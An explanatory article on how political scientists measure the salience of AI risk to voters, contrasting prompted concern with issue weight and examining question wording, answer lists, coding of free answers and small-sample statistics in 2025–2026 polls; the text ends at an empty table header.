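# Measuring how much AI risk matters to voters

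## What issue salience means and why concern does not measure it

Issue salience is how much a political issue occupies a person's mind and affects their political choices. Political scientists try to measure it because people hold views on many subjects but act on few of them. AI shows how wide this gap can be. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). A few weeks later, before the midterm elections, New York Times/Siena pollsters let voters name any issue as the one deciding their vote. Fewer than one in a hundred named AI or data centers, both nationally and in the battleground states (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026).

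Both polls could be right because they measured different things, and "salience" has long referred to several such things. In *A review of public issue salience*, Dennison (2019) found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory.

### Two voters

Take two invented voters, Marta and Owen, who live in the same congressional district.

A person's *position* is the side they take on an issue. Marta and Owen both want Congress to require outside safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model, so a poll about that proposal would record the same position for both.

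*Concern* is how much an issue worries a person. On a scale from 0 to 10, Marta rates her worry about AI at 9 and Owen rates his at 5. These answers express prompted concern, because the pollster brought up AI first.

*Accessibility* is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. If a pollster asks what matters in this election, Marta talks about groceries and rent, while Owen immediately says "AI". Marta thinks of AI only when someone brings it up, though the 9 she then gives is sincere. Accessibility can also shift with the news. After a week of headlines about an AI hacking incident, Marta might name AI too but still vote on prices.

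*Personal importance* is how much someone says they care about an issue. Marta and Owen again look alike on this measure, since both call AI "very important". Marta would say the same about prices, health care and schools, and the question doesn't limit how many issues she can rate that way. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison write in Good Authority (2024), a political science publication, that a respondent can rate every issue as very important, although people can think deeply about only a handful.

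That leaves *issue weight*, which is how much a candidate's position on an issue changes a person's vote. Political scientists usually express it with a spatial model, in which voters prefer the candidate whose positions lie closest to their own. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, writes the model for several issues at once:

$$U_i = a + B\sum_j b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|^x + u_i$$

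Here $U_i$ is how much voter $i$ likes a candidate, $S_{ij}$ is the voter's position on issue $j$, and $Q_j$ is the candidate's. The weight $b_{ij}$ is the share of attention the voter gives that issue, and each voter's weights add up to 1. $B$ is negative, so the voter likes the candidate less as the distance between their positions grows. The exponent $x$ can make large distances count disproportionately, but here it is 1. The constant is $a$, and $u_i$ covers everything else.

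Suppose candidate A agrees with Marta and Owen on AI but stands 4 points away from both on prices. Candidate B agrees with them on prices but stands 6 points away on AI. Marta gives prices a weight of 0.9 and AI a weight of 0.1. Her weighted distance is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from A and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 from B, so she votes for B, who opposes the safety tests she wants. Owen puts all his weight on AI, so his weighted distance is 0 from A and 6 from B, and he votes for A.

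Marta would switch only if her weight on AI rose above 0.4. Her worry could rise from 9 to 10 without changing her vote, because worry is not in the equation. It is plausible that growing worry raises the weight over time, but that claim needs separate evidence, which a concern scale does not provide.

### Importance and problems

In a 2005 journal article, Wlezien argued against measuring salience with the most-important-problem question, in which pollsters ask for the main problem facing the country. He says the question mixes an issue's *importance* with the degree to which it is a *problem*. Importance is the issue weight, $b$ in the equation. The degree to which an issue is a problem is the distance between the voter's preference and the actual policy or outcome. An important problem is the product of the two, and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

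An issue can matter a great deal to people without being a problem. Most people would presumably turn on a politician who endangered their tap water, but where the water is clean, nobody names it as a problem in a poll. Wlezien notes that complaints about the environment run in only one direction, since it is hard to imagine people objecting that it is too clean. An issue can also be a problem without mattering much to a voter. Marta thinks the government is handling AI badly, which makes it a problem for her, but it barely affects her vote.

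If Congress passed the safety tests, the distance would shrink and Owen might stop naming AI while still being ready to vote against anyone who tried to repeal the law. The number of people naming AI could therefore fall because those who care most got the policy they wanted.

The word "most" adds a further complication, since only one issue can come first. If inflation eased, Marta might begin to name AI without having changed her mind about it. Wlezien found this kind of displacement in Gallup's American data for 1973 to 2000. When the economy weakened, more people named economic problems and fewer named foreign ones. He compared these answers with an index of leading economic indicators and a survey measure of dislike for Russia, a stand-in for threats to national security. Together, the two measures accounted for about 73 percent of the variation over time in economic answers and just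 under 60 percent of the variation in foreign-policy answers. Changes in importance could explain at most the rest, some of which was ordinary survey error.

The indicators are crude and there are fewer than thirty yearly observations, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the direction of the result is harder to dismiss. Anyone who interprets a rise in mentions of AI as a rise in its importance has to rule out two other explanations, that problems with AI got worse or that another problem eased.

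Asking for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not remove the difficulty. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers to the two questions and found them strikingly similar. Both mostly followed how bad things seemed. "Most important issue" is also ambiguous, because respondents may name the issue that matters most to them or the one that seems to top the national agenda. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, examined this ambiguity with British survey data from 2005.

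Prompted concern falls on the problem side of Wlezien's division. Someone who says they are very worried about AI is describing how bad things are or may become, and has not had to compare AI with anything else. If 63 percent of people say they are worried, the issue's weight could still be almost anything.

Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested whether asking people how important an issue is to them measures its weight in their votes, using questions that the American National Election Study had introduced in 1979 and 1980. If it did, people's opinions on the issues they called important should have shaped their votes more strongly than their other opinions did, but Niemi and Bartels found no such difference. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, review later studies that found the opposite. In those studies, the more importance people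 attached to a policy opinion, the better it predicted their choice of candidate. This disagreement is a good reason to use separate terms for personal importance, which people report themselves, and issue weight, which researchers have to infer from people's choices.

### Issue publics

An issue public is the minority of people who care strongly about one issue and act on it. Howe and Krosnick trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who set it out in 1964 after studying surveys in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, when random answers would have produced ten.

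Converse focused on the question with the least stable answers, which was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. The answers fitted a population in which one group held a fixed opinion and repeated it each time, while everyone else answered as if at random. Most other questions fitted this pattern less well, and some people apparently did change their minds. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful opinion on a given controversy, even one that political leaders have fought over for years, and that researchers studying that controversy should set these people aside. The people who remain are the controversy's issue public, which for the question about government and business was less than a fifth of the electorate.

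Membership did not simply follow general interest in politics, either. One person might have firm views on race and none on foreign aid, and a neighbour might have the reverse. On AI, a national poll therefore averages Owen's answers with those of many people who are not really taking part in the argument. Marta is one of them when she votes, even though she is worried.

A small issue public can still decide a close election. Suppose 1 percent of a district's 300,000 voters vote on AI alone. If those 3,000 people would otherwise have split evenly but all choose the same candidate, the margin moves by 3,000 votes, enough to overturn any result closer than one percentage point. But if nobody votes on an issue, a candidate who takes the unpopular side loses no votes over it, even if polls show a large majority on the other side.

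Kustov and Dennison add that members of issue publics are more likely to vote, give money and press officials through letters and protests. They say this helps explain why gun control in the United States has majority support in polls but keeps losing to a smaller group of voters who care more. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political action committees (groups that raise and spend campaign money) in favour of AI safety, drew the same lesson before the 2026 midterms. Hashim and colleagues quote him describing politics as "stitching together intense voters". Carson has an obvious interest in believing this, but the gun control example comes from Kustov and Dennison, not from him.

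However, voters can act on an issue only if they see the candidates taking clear and different positions on it, as Howe and Krosnick point out. For the arithmetic to hold, the 3,000 people must also be open to changing their votes. If they were all going to vote for the same party anyway, their passion about AI won't change the result in November, though it might affect a primary.

### Votes, donations and support for regulation

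*Predictive validity* is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome. To test it, a pollster asks people about AI in September, finds out in November what they did, and checks whether the September answers improve a forecast of what they did. That forecast should already include party loyalty, since party alone predicts most American votes. Three outcomes matter for AI risk, and a measure that predicts one well may be useless for another.

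Support for regulation is the easiest attitude to express. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for independent safety standards for AI companies at 86 percent and concern about a threat to human survival at 73 percent. Agreeing to a proposal over the telephone takes no effort and rules out nothing else, so concern may well predict support. What people name as the country's main problem may predict support poorly. Jennings and Wlezien (2015), in *Preferences, Problems and Representation*, found that such answers corresponded poorly over time with what the public wanted government to spend money on.

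A voter has to weigh every issue in a single choice. Marta sincerely worries about AI and supports safety tests, but grocery prices matter more to her vote. A measure is unlikely to predict that vote unless it captures how much weight she gives each issue.

Unlike a vote, a donation can support a single issue at any time, whether or not candidates disagree about it. Marta could send $20 to an AI safety organisation in the same week that she votes for candidate B. Feeling threatened also seems to matter more for donations. Howe and Krosnick describe a study in which women who favoured legal abortion received a letter warning that politicians were working to restrict it. The warning made them more likely to give money to an organisation fighting the change, and it prompted more action than news of a chance to win further rights. People who considered an issue personally important were especially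 likely to respond to such threats. Worry might therefore predict donations within an issue public even where it fails to predict votes nationally.

Salience may also influence other political acts. *Issue Salience and Public Opinion* analysed a 1988 telephone survey of 746 Indiana residents about the federal budget deficit. Those for whom the deficit was more salient were more likely to sign petitions, attend meetings, write letters and vote. These are correlations from a single survey, so it is also possible that attending meetings about the deficit made it more salient.

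### Samples and margins of error

A *probability sample* gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, as when a pollster draws addresses at random from a list that covers the country. Many online polls instead rely on people who signed up to take surveys. Weighting can make such a panel match the population on age, sex or education, but it cannot guarantee a match on interest in AI, which might well differ between people who sign up for surveys and people who don't. Howe and Krosnick warn that internet samples without random selection can produce biased results.

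The *margin of error* describes how far a result is likely to stray through the luck of the draw. AP-NORC (2025), a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,289 adults in October 2025 and gave a margin of plus or minus 3.8 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. If the center repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For a result near 50 percent, the textbook formula for a simple random sample is

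$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1289}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 points. Published margins are usually wider than this because weighting some respondents more heavily than others makes the sample less precise. The margin says nothing about errors of other kinds, such as a leading question or an opinion that the respondent invented on the spot.

The margin of error also shrinks for results near zero, which can make them look more precise than they are. In a sample like AP-NORC's, an answer that 1 percent of people give has a margin of roughly 0.8 points, so the true figure could be as low as 0.2 percent or as high as 1.8 percent, a ninefold range. A rise from 1 percent to 1.5 percent between two such polls would be indistinguishable from noise.

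One percent of 1,289 people is about 13. A researcher who wanted at least 200 people like Owen, to learn how they vote, would need to interview about 20,000 people.

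## Asking for the most important problem, with and without a list

The simplest way to look for people like Owen is to ask voters to name the country's most important problem and count how many mention AI. Gallup has asked Americans some form of this question since the 1930s. Pollsters usually ask it early in the interview, before another question can suggest an answer.

Pollsters who ask for the most important problem must decide whether to ask about the country or the respondent's own vote, whether to ask about the present or the future, how many answers to accept, and whether to offer a list. Without a list, someone also has to sort the answers into categories. Depending on these decisions, the share of respondents naming AI in 2026 polls ranged from under half a percent to more than a third.

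### The country's problem or the voter's

On 21–24 August 2026, Ipsos, which conducts polls for the news agency Reuters, asked 1,215 adults "what is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" and gave them a list of answers. Among registered voters, 22 percent chose "Economy, unemployment, and jobs" (Ipsos, 2026). A week later Ipsos asked people about their own vote, and 47 percent of registered voters said the cost of living would be the single most important factor in it (Ipsos, *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters heading into 2026 midterms*, 2026).

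Part of the gap probably comes from the answer options, because the first list didn't include the cost of living. But the questions also measure different things. In the first poll, 11 percent of registered voters chose corruption and 16 percent chose threats to democratic values, and some of those people may well choose a candidate based on their grocery bills.

People could name AI as the country's most important problem but not as the most important issue for their vote, or the reverse. A retired engineer might think AI is the greatest danger facing the United States but see no difference between the candidates on it, so he would name AI for the country and something else for his vote. His situation may be common. In July 2026, 52 percent of adults told Ipsos they didn't know which party had the better approach to AI, compared with 27 percent for the economy and 21 percent for immigration.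 A woman whose town is fighting over a planned data center might choose a candidate based on data centers without considering them a national problem.

The own-vote version comes closer to measuring issue weight, which is why exit polls use it, but it still relies on people to explain their own choices correctly. Replacing "problem" with "issue" matters much less, since Jennings and Wlezien found that the two words produced very similar answers.

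### One answer or several

A voter who says "groceries" when a pollster accepts one answer might say groceries, rent, health care, schools and AI, in that order, when the pollster accepts five. The published table usually counts her fifth answer, AI, the same as another voter's first.

For *2026* (2025), AP-NORC asked 1,146 American adults on 4–8 December 2025 "which problems would you like the government to be working on" in 2026. People could list up to five in their own words. Among those who listed at least one, 44 percent named immigration. Two months later, Ipsos asked 1,117 adults to choose a single problem from a list, and 9 percent chose immigration. Opinion may have shifted a little between December and February, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

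Gallup also counts more than one answer from some people, so the monthly percentages in its *Most Important Problem* tables for March to September 2026 add up to between 133 and 137 percent. In Britain, the monthly Ipsos Issues Index first asks for the most important issue facing the country and then for other important issues, so readers have to check whether an Ipsos percentage covers the first answer or all of them.

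An advantage of allowing several answers is that a new worry need not displace an old one. When inflation jumps, someone who can give five answers can add inflation and still name AI. A pollster who records the order of each person's answers can also report the first answers separately, which gives both a single-answer and a multiple-answer measure.

### Today or the future

The standard question asks about problems "today", which is awkward for a danger that most people place in the future. Climate change poses the same difficulty, which David Yeager and colleagues studied in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011). They ran three experiments inside national surveys, two online and one by telephone. They asked some respondents the standard question about the country today and asked others to name the most serious problem that will face the world in the future if nothing is done to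 stop it.

People rarely mentioned global warming or the environment when asked the traditional question, but these were the most common answers to the future question. Jon Krosnick, one of the researchers, reported in the New York Times in 2010 that 49 percent answered the traditional question with the economy or unemployment and 1 percent with the environment or global warming. On the future question, 10 percent named the economy and 25 percent named the environment or global warming.

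The second question asks about the world rather than the country and the future rather than the present, and it tells people to imagine that nobody acts. A pollster who runs only these two versions can't tell which change made the answers differ. All three changes probably make people more likely to name AI, because predictions of AI disaster are usually about the whole world, some years from now, if nobody intervenes.

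The future question would therefore be a good way to find people who see AI as a great danger but not as a current problem. But it would be poor at identifying people who vote on AI, because it excludes current problems, and most of the problems that compete for a vote in November are current. Large numbers of Americans could tell pollsters that warming was the world's most serious future problem while very few named it as the country's most important problem at the time.

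### Free answers and lists

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, showed how strongly a list can shape people's answers. They randomly split a national telephone sample of about 350 Americans. One half answered the usual open question about the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers read the other half a list of four problems that people rarely volunteer and invited them to name a different one if they preferred.

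| Problem | Open question | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1.2% | 32.0% |
| Pollution | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Legalised abortion | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Energy shortage | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| All four together | 2.4% | 60.0% |

Most people chose a problem from the list even though they were invited to name something else. The list was deliberately odd, and no working pollster would leave out the economy, but an ordinary list can also greatly increase the share of people who choose a problem that few would name unprompted.

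Open questions, like lists, can distort answers. In a second experiment, Schuman and Scott asked for the most important national or world event or change of the previous fifty years. About 1 percent of people who answered freely named the invention of the computer, while about 30 percent chose it when it was on a list. Few people would call that choice unreasonable. The word "event" had probably led the first group to think of wars and assassinations, which limited their answers. "Problem facing the country" may likewise lead people to think of whatever politicians are arguing about, and until recently that did not include AI.

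Nuclear war is the closest historical parallel to AI risk, because many people fear it as a threat to survival but it seldom affects their daily lives. In the 1980s few Americans named it as the country's main problem. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions*, compared free answers with answers from a list that included nuclear war, and more people chose it from the list than volunteered it. The list may have reminded them of a real fear, or it may have given them a serious-sounding answer that they would have forgotten by the next day. The comparison alone can't show which, and the same doubt applies to anyone who picks AI from a list.

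For an issue that few people name, an open-ended question is the better measure of how easily it comes to mind. A list measures how the issue compares with the others the pollster chose to include. Best-worst scaling, in which people choose repeatedly from small sets of issues, at least shows every issue equally often.

Readers also need to check which format a poll used, since the same pollster may use both. YouGov (2026) described the most-important-issue question as open and coded on the contents page of its 2–5 October 2026 poll for The Economist. In the next week's poll, on 10–12 October, YouGov titled the table "Most Important Issue", which suggests a list. Anyone who plotted the two results as a trend could mistake a change of format for a change of opinion.

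### Sorting free answers

A person or a program has to code free answers by assigning each one to a category. AP-NORC used a software platform for the first pass. A human coder then checked the codes, and the researchers merged them into broader topics.

Small decisions about how to code answers can create apparent trends. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of people in AP-NORC's polls who mentioned inflation fell from 29 to 17 percent, while the share who mentioned the cost of living rose from 8 to 18 percent. People had probably begun to describe the same worry in different words, which the coding scheme put in a separate row. Someone who looked only at the inflation row would conclude that worry about prices had nearly halved.

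Concern about AI is easier to miss than concern about inflation, because people often talk about AI's effects without naming it. Gallup's published table has no row for AI, and the nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology". Here are five invented answers and the Gallup rows where a coder might reasonably put them.

| Invented answer | Likely row |
|---|---|
| "Losing my job to a machine" | Unemployment/Jobs |
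| "My electric bill since the data center opened" | High cost of living/Inflation |
| "Fake videos of candidates" | Elections/Election reform/Democracy |
| "Nobody in Washington understands AI" | The government/Poor leadership |
| "Computers taking over" | Advancement of computers/technology |

All five people are worried about AI, but only one would be counted in the technology row. That row might also include someone annoyed that children spend all day on their phones, so its total could be higher or lower than the number of people worried about AI.

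Gallup's rows put some limit on how many answers about AI could have been coded as something else. The jobs row never rose above 3 percent between March and September 2026 and stood at 1 percent in September, so it would add little even if everyone in it had meant AI. The row for government and poor leadership could include more such answers, since it held between 25 and 30 percent each month, but it seems unlikely that many of those people were thinking about AI.

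Broader categories hide more detail. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) sorted answers from 107 countries and areas into 12 categories. The largest were economic issues, with a median of 23 percent across countries, and work, with 10 percent. A worker's fear of being replaced by a machine would presumably be counted in one of these two and not reported separately.

A category can also be too broad. The New York Times/Siena polls group "AI or data centers" together. That category could include both people who fear that AI will escape human control and people who are angry about noise, water use or an electricity bill but have no opinion about AI. These groups could want different laws and support different candidates. As a measure of concern about AI risk in the narrow sense, the combined figure is too high by the number of people who meant only data centers.

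A better scheme would give each answer one code for the cause and another for the harm. "Losing my job to a machine" would then count under both AI and jobs, and a researcher could total either. Two people should code the answers independently, but the usual percentage of agreement is almost useless for something this rare. Suppose each coder finds 8 AI answers among 1,500 and they pick entirely different ones. They disagree on only 16 answers, so their agreement rate is 98.9 percent. Cohen's kappa is a better check because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and here it would be about zero.

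### What these questions have found about AI

AI gets a very small share of answers to open questions. According to Hashim and colleagues, less than 0.5 percent of respondents in the national Times/Siena poll of October 2026 named AI and data centers, which tied for 19th, while 22 percent named the economy. In Gallup's series, the technology category was at 1 percent in April, below 0.5 percent from May to July, and 1 percent again in August and September. AI was not in AP-NORC's top ten for December 2025, even though people could give five answers. The tenth topic, taxes, had 13 percent, so AI's absence rules out only a larger share than that.

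Questions that offer a list of issues produce higher figures. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts chose AI as "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority". The figure in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll was 3 percent.

By far the highest figure comes from Public First, a British research firm unconnected to the American political group Public First Action. In its poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries.

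| Poll | What people had to name | Answers | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena, October 2026, US, in Hashim and colleagues | Issue deciding their vote | One, free | Under 0.5% (with data centers) |
| Times/Siena, October 2026, battleground states, in Hashim and colleagues | Issue deciding their vote | One, free | Under 1% (with data centers) |
| Gallup, March–September 2026, US | Country's most important problem | Several, free | Under 0.5% to 1% (computers and technology) |
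| Navigator Research, May 2026, contested US districts | Top priority for Congress | One, from a list | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, US, in Hashim and colleagues | Country's most important problem | One, from a list | 3% |
| Public First, 2026, 15 countries, in GZERO Media | Top concerns for the next five years | Several | Just over a third |

The Public First figure is consistent with the others. People could name several concerns, and the question asked about the coming years and about concerns in general, rather than about a vote or a task for the government. Each of these choices tends to raise the share for AI, and together they could explain most of the gap between 1 percent and 33 percent. Differences between countries could explain some of the rest, although the survey doesn't suggest that Americans were unusually relaxed about AI. People in the United States and Canada had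 the most negative views on whether AI would improve society.

The Times/Siena figure is the most relevant in the table for estimating how many Americans have an AI-related issue foremost in mind when they vote. It is also the strictest, since it excludes people for whom AI comes a close second.

### The option missing from the Reuters/Ipsos list

The Reuters/Ipsos poll gave no figure for AI throughout the summer of 2026, then 3 percent in October. The published lists show why it would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI had become an issue for voters.

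| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults interviewed | AI on the list? | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 13–16 February | 1,117 | No | 7% |
| Ipsos | March | 1,272 | No | 6% |
| Ipsos | 15–18 May | 1,271 | No | 8% |
| Ipsos | 24–26 July | 1,248 | No | 9% |
| Ipsos | 21–24 August | 1,215 | No | 7% |

In all five polls, people chose among the same 14 named problems, from the economy to public health, none of which was AI. Owen would have had to pick "Other". By May, Ipsos was also asking which party had the better approach to AI, which it had not asked in February, but the list of problems stayed the same until at least 24 August. Ipsos must have added AI to the published results between then and the October poll, presumably as a new option on the list.

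The earlier share for AI is therefore unknown. Between 6 and 9 percent chose "Other", and any number of them may have had AI in mind. Some people who would have chosen AI may also have settled for a similar problem on the list, such as jobs. Given Schuman and Scott's experiment, some of October's 3 percent may have chosen AI only because they saw it on the list.

October's "Other" figure could hint at where the AI responses came from. If it fell by about three points when AI was added to the list, the people who chose AI would probably have chosen "Other" before. If it stayed the same, they probably would have chosen one of the listed problems. This evidence would be weak, because "Other" moved between 6 and 9 percent while the list was unchanged. A much better method is to give the old list to a random half of the sample and the new list to the other half for one month. Without that, the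 AI series starts in October, and only a later poll with the same list could give evidence of a rise.

Navigator Research presents its own new options more clearly. Its table marks AI as "N/A" in all four earlier polls, which went back to February 2025. At least six other options were new in May 2026, including housing, election integrity and reining in government overreach. Together with AI, these took about 15 percent of the answers, which would otherwise have gone to other options. For example, government corruption fell from 18 to 15 percent between February and May, but 6 percent chose the new, similar-sounding option of government overreach. The pollster also changed the set of districts in May, so even the options that stayed on the list are hard to compare with earlier polls.

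### Eight people in 1,500

If 8 people in a poll of 1,500 name AI, that is 0.53 percent, which most tables would print as 1 percent or 0.5 percent. The usual margin of error formula works badly for a count this small. With only 2 mentions, it would give a range that starts below zero.

A better choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It contains the true shares that would make the observed count unsurprising. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of respondents and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

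$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 8 mentions among 1,500 people, the numerator is 0.0066 ± 0.0039 and the denominator is 1.0026, so the interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.0 percent. Among 100 million voters, that is about 300,000 to 1 million people.

Weighting widens the interval further. AP-NORC's December 2025 poll had a margin of error of 4.0 points after weighting, the same as a simple random sample of 600 people. If we use 600 instead of the 1,146 people who answered, the interval for a share of 0.53 percent is roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

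Small counts make ranks especially unreliable. Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked above crime, gun policies and racism in the Times/Siena battleground poll. Less than 1 percent of respondents named AI, so less than 1 percent named each of the other three, and a handful of people separated them. Suppose 14 people out of 1,500 name AI and 8 name crime. If equal shares of all voters would name each issue, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29 times in 100.

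The ranking also depends on the coding. The list that Hashim and colleagues describe separates crime from gun policies but puts AI and data centers together. If the coders had combined crime with guns and separated AI from data centers, crime and guns might have ranked above AI in the same interviews. The "joint 19th" ranking is similarly unreliable, because the percentages further down a long table are so close that one or two answers can move an issue several places.

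Their claim that AI ranked above education in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll is only slightly better supported. If the poll had about 1,200 respondents like the earlier ones, AI's 3 percent is about 36 people, with an interval of 2.2 to 4.1 percent. Education had 2 percent in August, or about 24 people. If education's share was the same in October, a gap of this size would occur by chance around 15 times in 100 even if the two issues were equally common. The poll supports saying that AI was in the same range as education, which is still notable for a topic that was not on the list two months earlier.

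Hashim and colleagues also write that the Times/Siena figure was higher in the battleground states than nationally. But the reported results, "less than 1%" and "less than 0.5%", are upper limits, so both would be correct even if the true figure were 0.4 percent in both places.

Detecting trends requires large samples. If one poll of 1,500 finds 8 mentions and the next finds 15, the share has almost doubled, but the difference is within sampling noise. Each poll would need about 4,700 respondents to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real increase from 0.5 to 1 percent. Rounding can also make small changes look larger. Gallup's figure for technology went from below 0.5 percent in July to 1 percent in August, which in a poll of 1,000 people could reflect a change from 4 mentions to 5.

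Pollsters who ask the same question every month can partly solve this problem by combining their polls. Seven polls of 1,000 people with 35 mentions in total also give a share of 0.5 percent, but the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 0.7 percent. However, the combined figure describes the whole seven months, so pollsters can't use it to tell whether a particular event, such as a hacking incident in July, changed anyone's answer.

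## Questions that prompt concern about AI or support for regulating it

Headlines about public fear of AI and most claims that the public wants it regulated rely on survey questions that bring up AI before respondents do.

### How a concern scale produces its number

A pollster using a closed concern scale describes a danger, offers a few answers ranging from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all", and usually adds the top two together. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, and combined them as 73 percent in its headline. Someone who has lost sleep over AI and someone who first thought about it during the call would both count towards that total.

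As with importance ratings, people can give every issue a high score. In an April 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,103 adults, between 36 and 74 percent called each of 13 national problems "a very big problem" (Gracia and Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). AI was not on the list. The 13 percentages add up to 679, so the average person gave the top rating to almost seven problems. Unemployment tied for last at 36 percent, still far above the few percent who name jobs in Gallup's open question. A high score for AI therefore means little unless it can be compared with scores for other issues in the same poll.

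The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction and about their priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 to 6 percent of everyone else. The difference could be somewhat larger because the figures are rounded, but expecting AI to end humanity was barely related to treating it as a priority.

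"Don't care" is a harsh description of these voters. Some may see no candidate who would reduce the danger, and others may have said "likely" without much thought.

### Opinions invented on the spot

George Bishop and colleagues showed how readily people answer questions they have never considered. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), they asked Cincinnati-area residents whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. About a third took a side. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter, fewer than one in ten said they did.

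AI is real and constantly in the news, so probably fewer than a third of answers to a question about general worry are non-attitudes. The share may be closer to a third for questions about licensing, independent audits or federal limits on state AI laws.

A small study at Harvard suggests that newcomers' answers about extinction are less settled than other people's. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience before and after a talk and discussion that lasted about an hour, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight gave the same answer both times. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares, who gave the talk, campaigns on the issue.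 The results show that a newcomer's answer in a poll can be a poor guide to what he or she will think after hearing more. They don't show that the first answer was invented, because people may have learned something at the event.

A "no opinion" option can filter out answers from people who have no opinion, but it can also remove real opinions. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that people often chose the option to save effort, and that leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time.

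### Agreement bias and one-sided wording

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured this bias in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they asked some Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, about 60 percent agreed. When they asked others whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, about 57 percent agreed. Nobody can consistently hold both views, so the two figures should not have added up to more than 100 percent.

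Polls about AI often use statements of this type. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21 percent must have agreed with both. Unlike the statements about crime, these two can both be true, so the overlap doesn't prove bias. But a pollster who had asked about only one of them could have reported that the public was worried or that it was hopeful, depending on which statement they chose.

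Checking which answer agreement bias would favour helps in interpreting a poll. Volcovici and Lange report that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, 33 percent agreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, while 64 percent disagreed. Agreement bias would have raised the 33 percent, so if anything the poll understated the opposition.

Advocacy groups sometimes include reasons for concern in their survey questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) contains a question about whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", with nuclear weapons and blackmail among the examples. Respondents who knew nothing about AI would have learned of these possible dangers from the question. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure.

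ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters. One question was how concerned they were that officials negotiate data-center agreements without public input, "sidelining voters who deserve a say". Seventy-seven percent were concerned and 8 percent were unsure. On another question, which presented arguments for and against data centers side by side, 15 percent were unsure.

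### How concerned Americans say they are

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. A month later, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reported that 63 percent of 1,100 likely voters were more concerned and 14 percent were more excited.

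The two polls offered different middle options, so the difference in their results does not necessarily mean that concern grew. Pew's middle option was "equally concerned and excited", which suits anyone with mixed feelings, and 37 percent chose it. In Emerson's poll, the middle group was neither concerned nor excited, and it made up 22 percent. Among people who chose a side, 85 percent in Pew's poll and 82 percent in Emerson's were concerned.

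The public can look much more favourable to AI when a poll offers no middle option. *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it was good. A company could cite the 42 percent as good news, while a campaigner could cite Pew's 9 percent.

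Questions about extinction vary even more, because they set different thresholds.

| Poll, 2026 | What people judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
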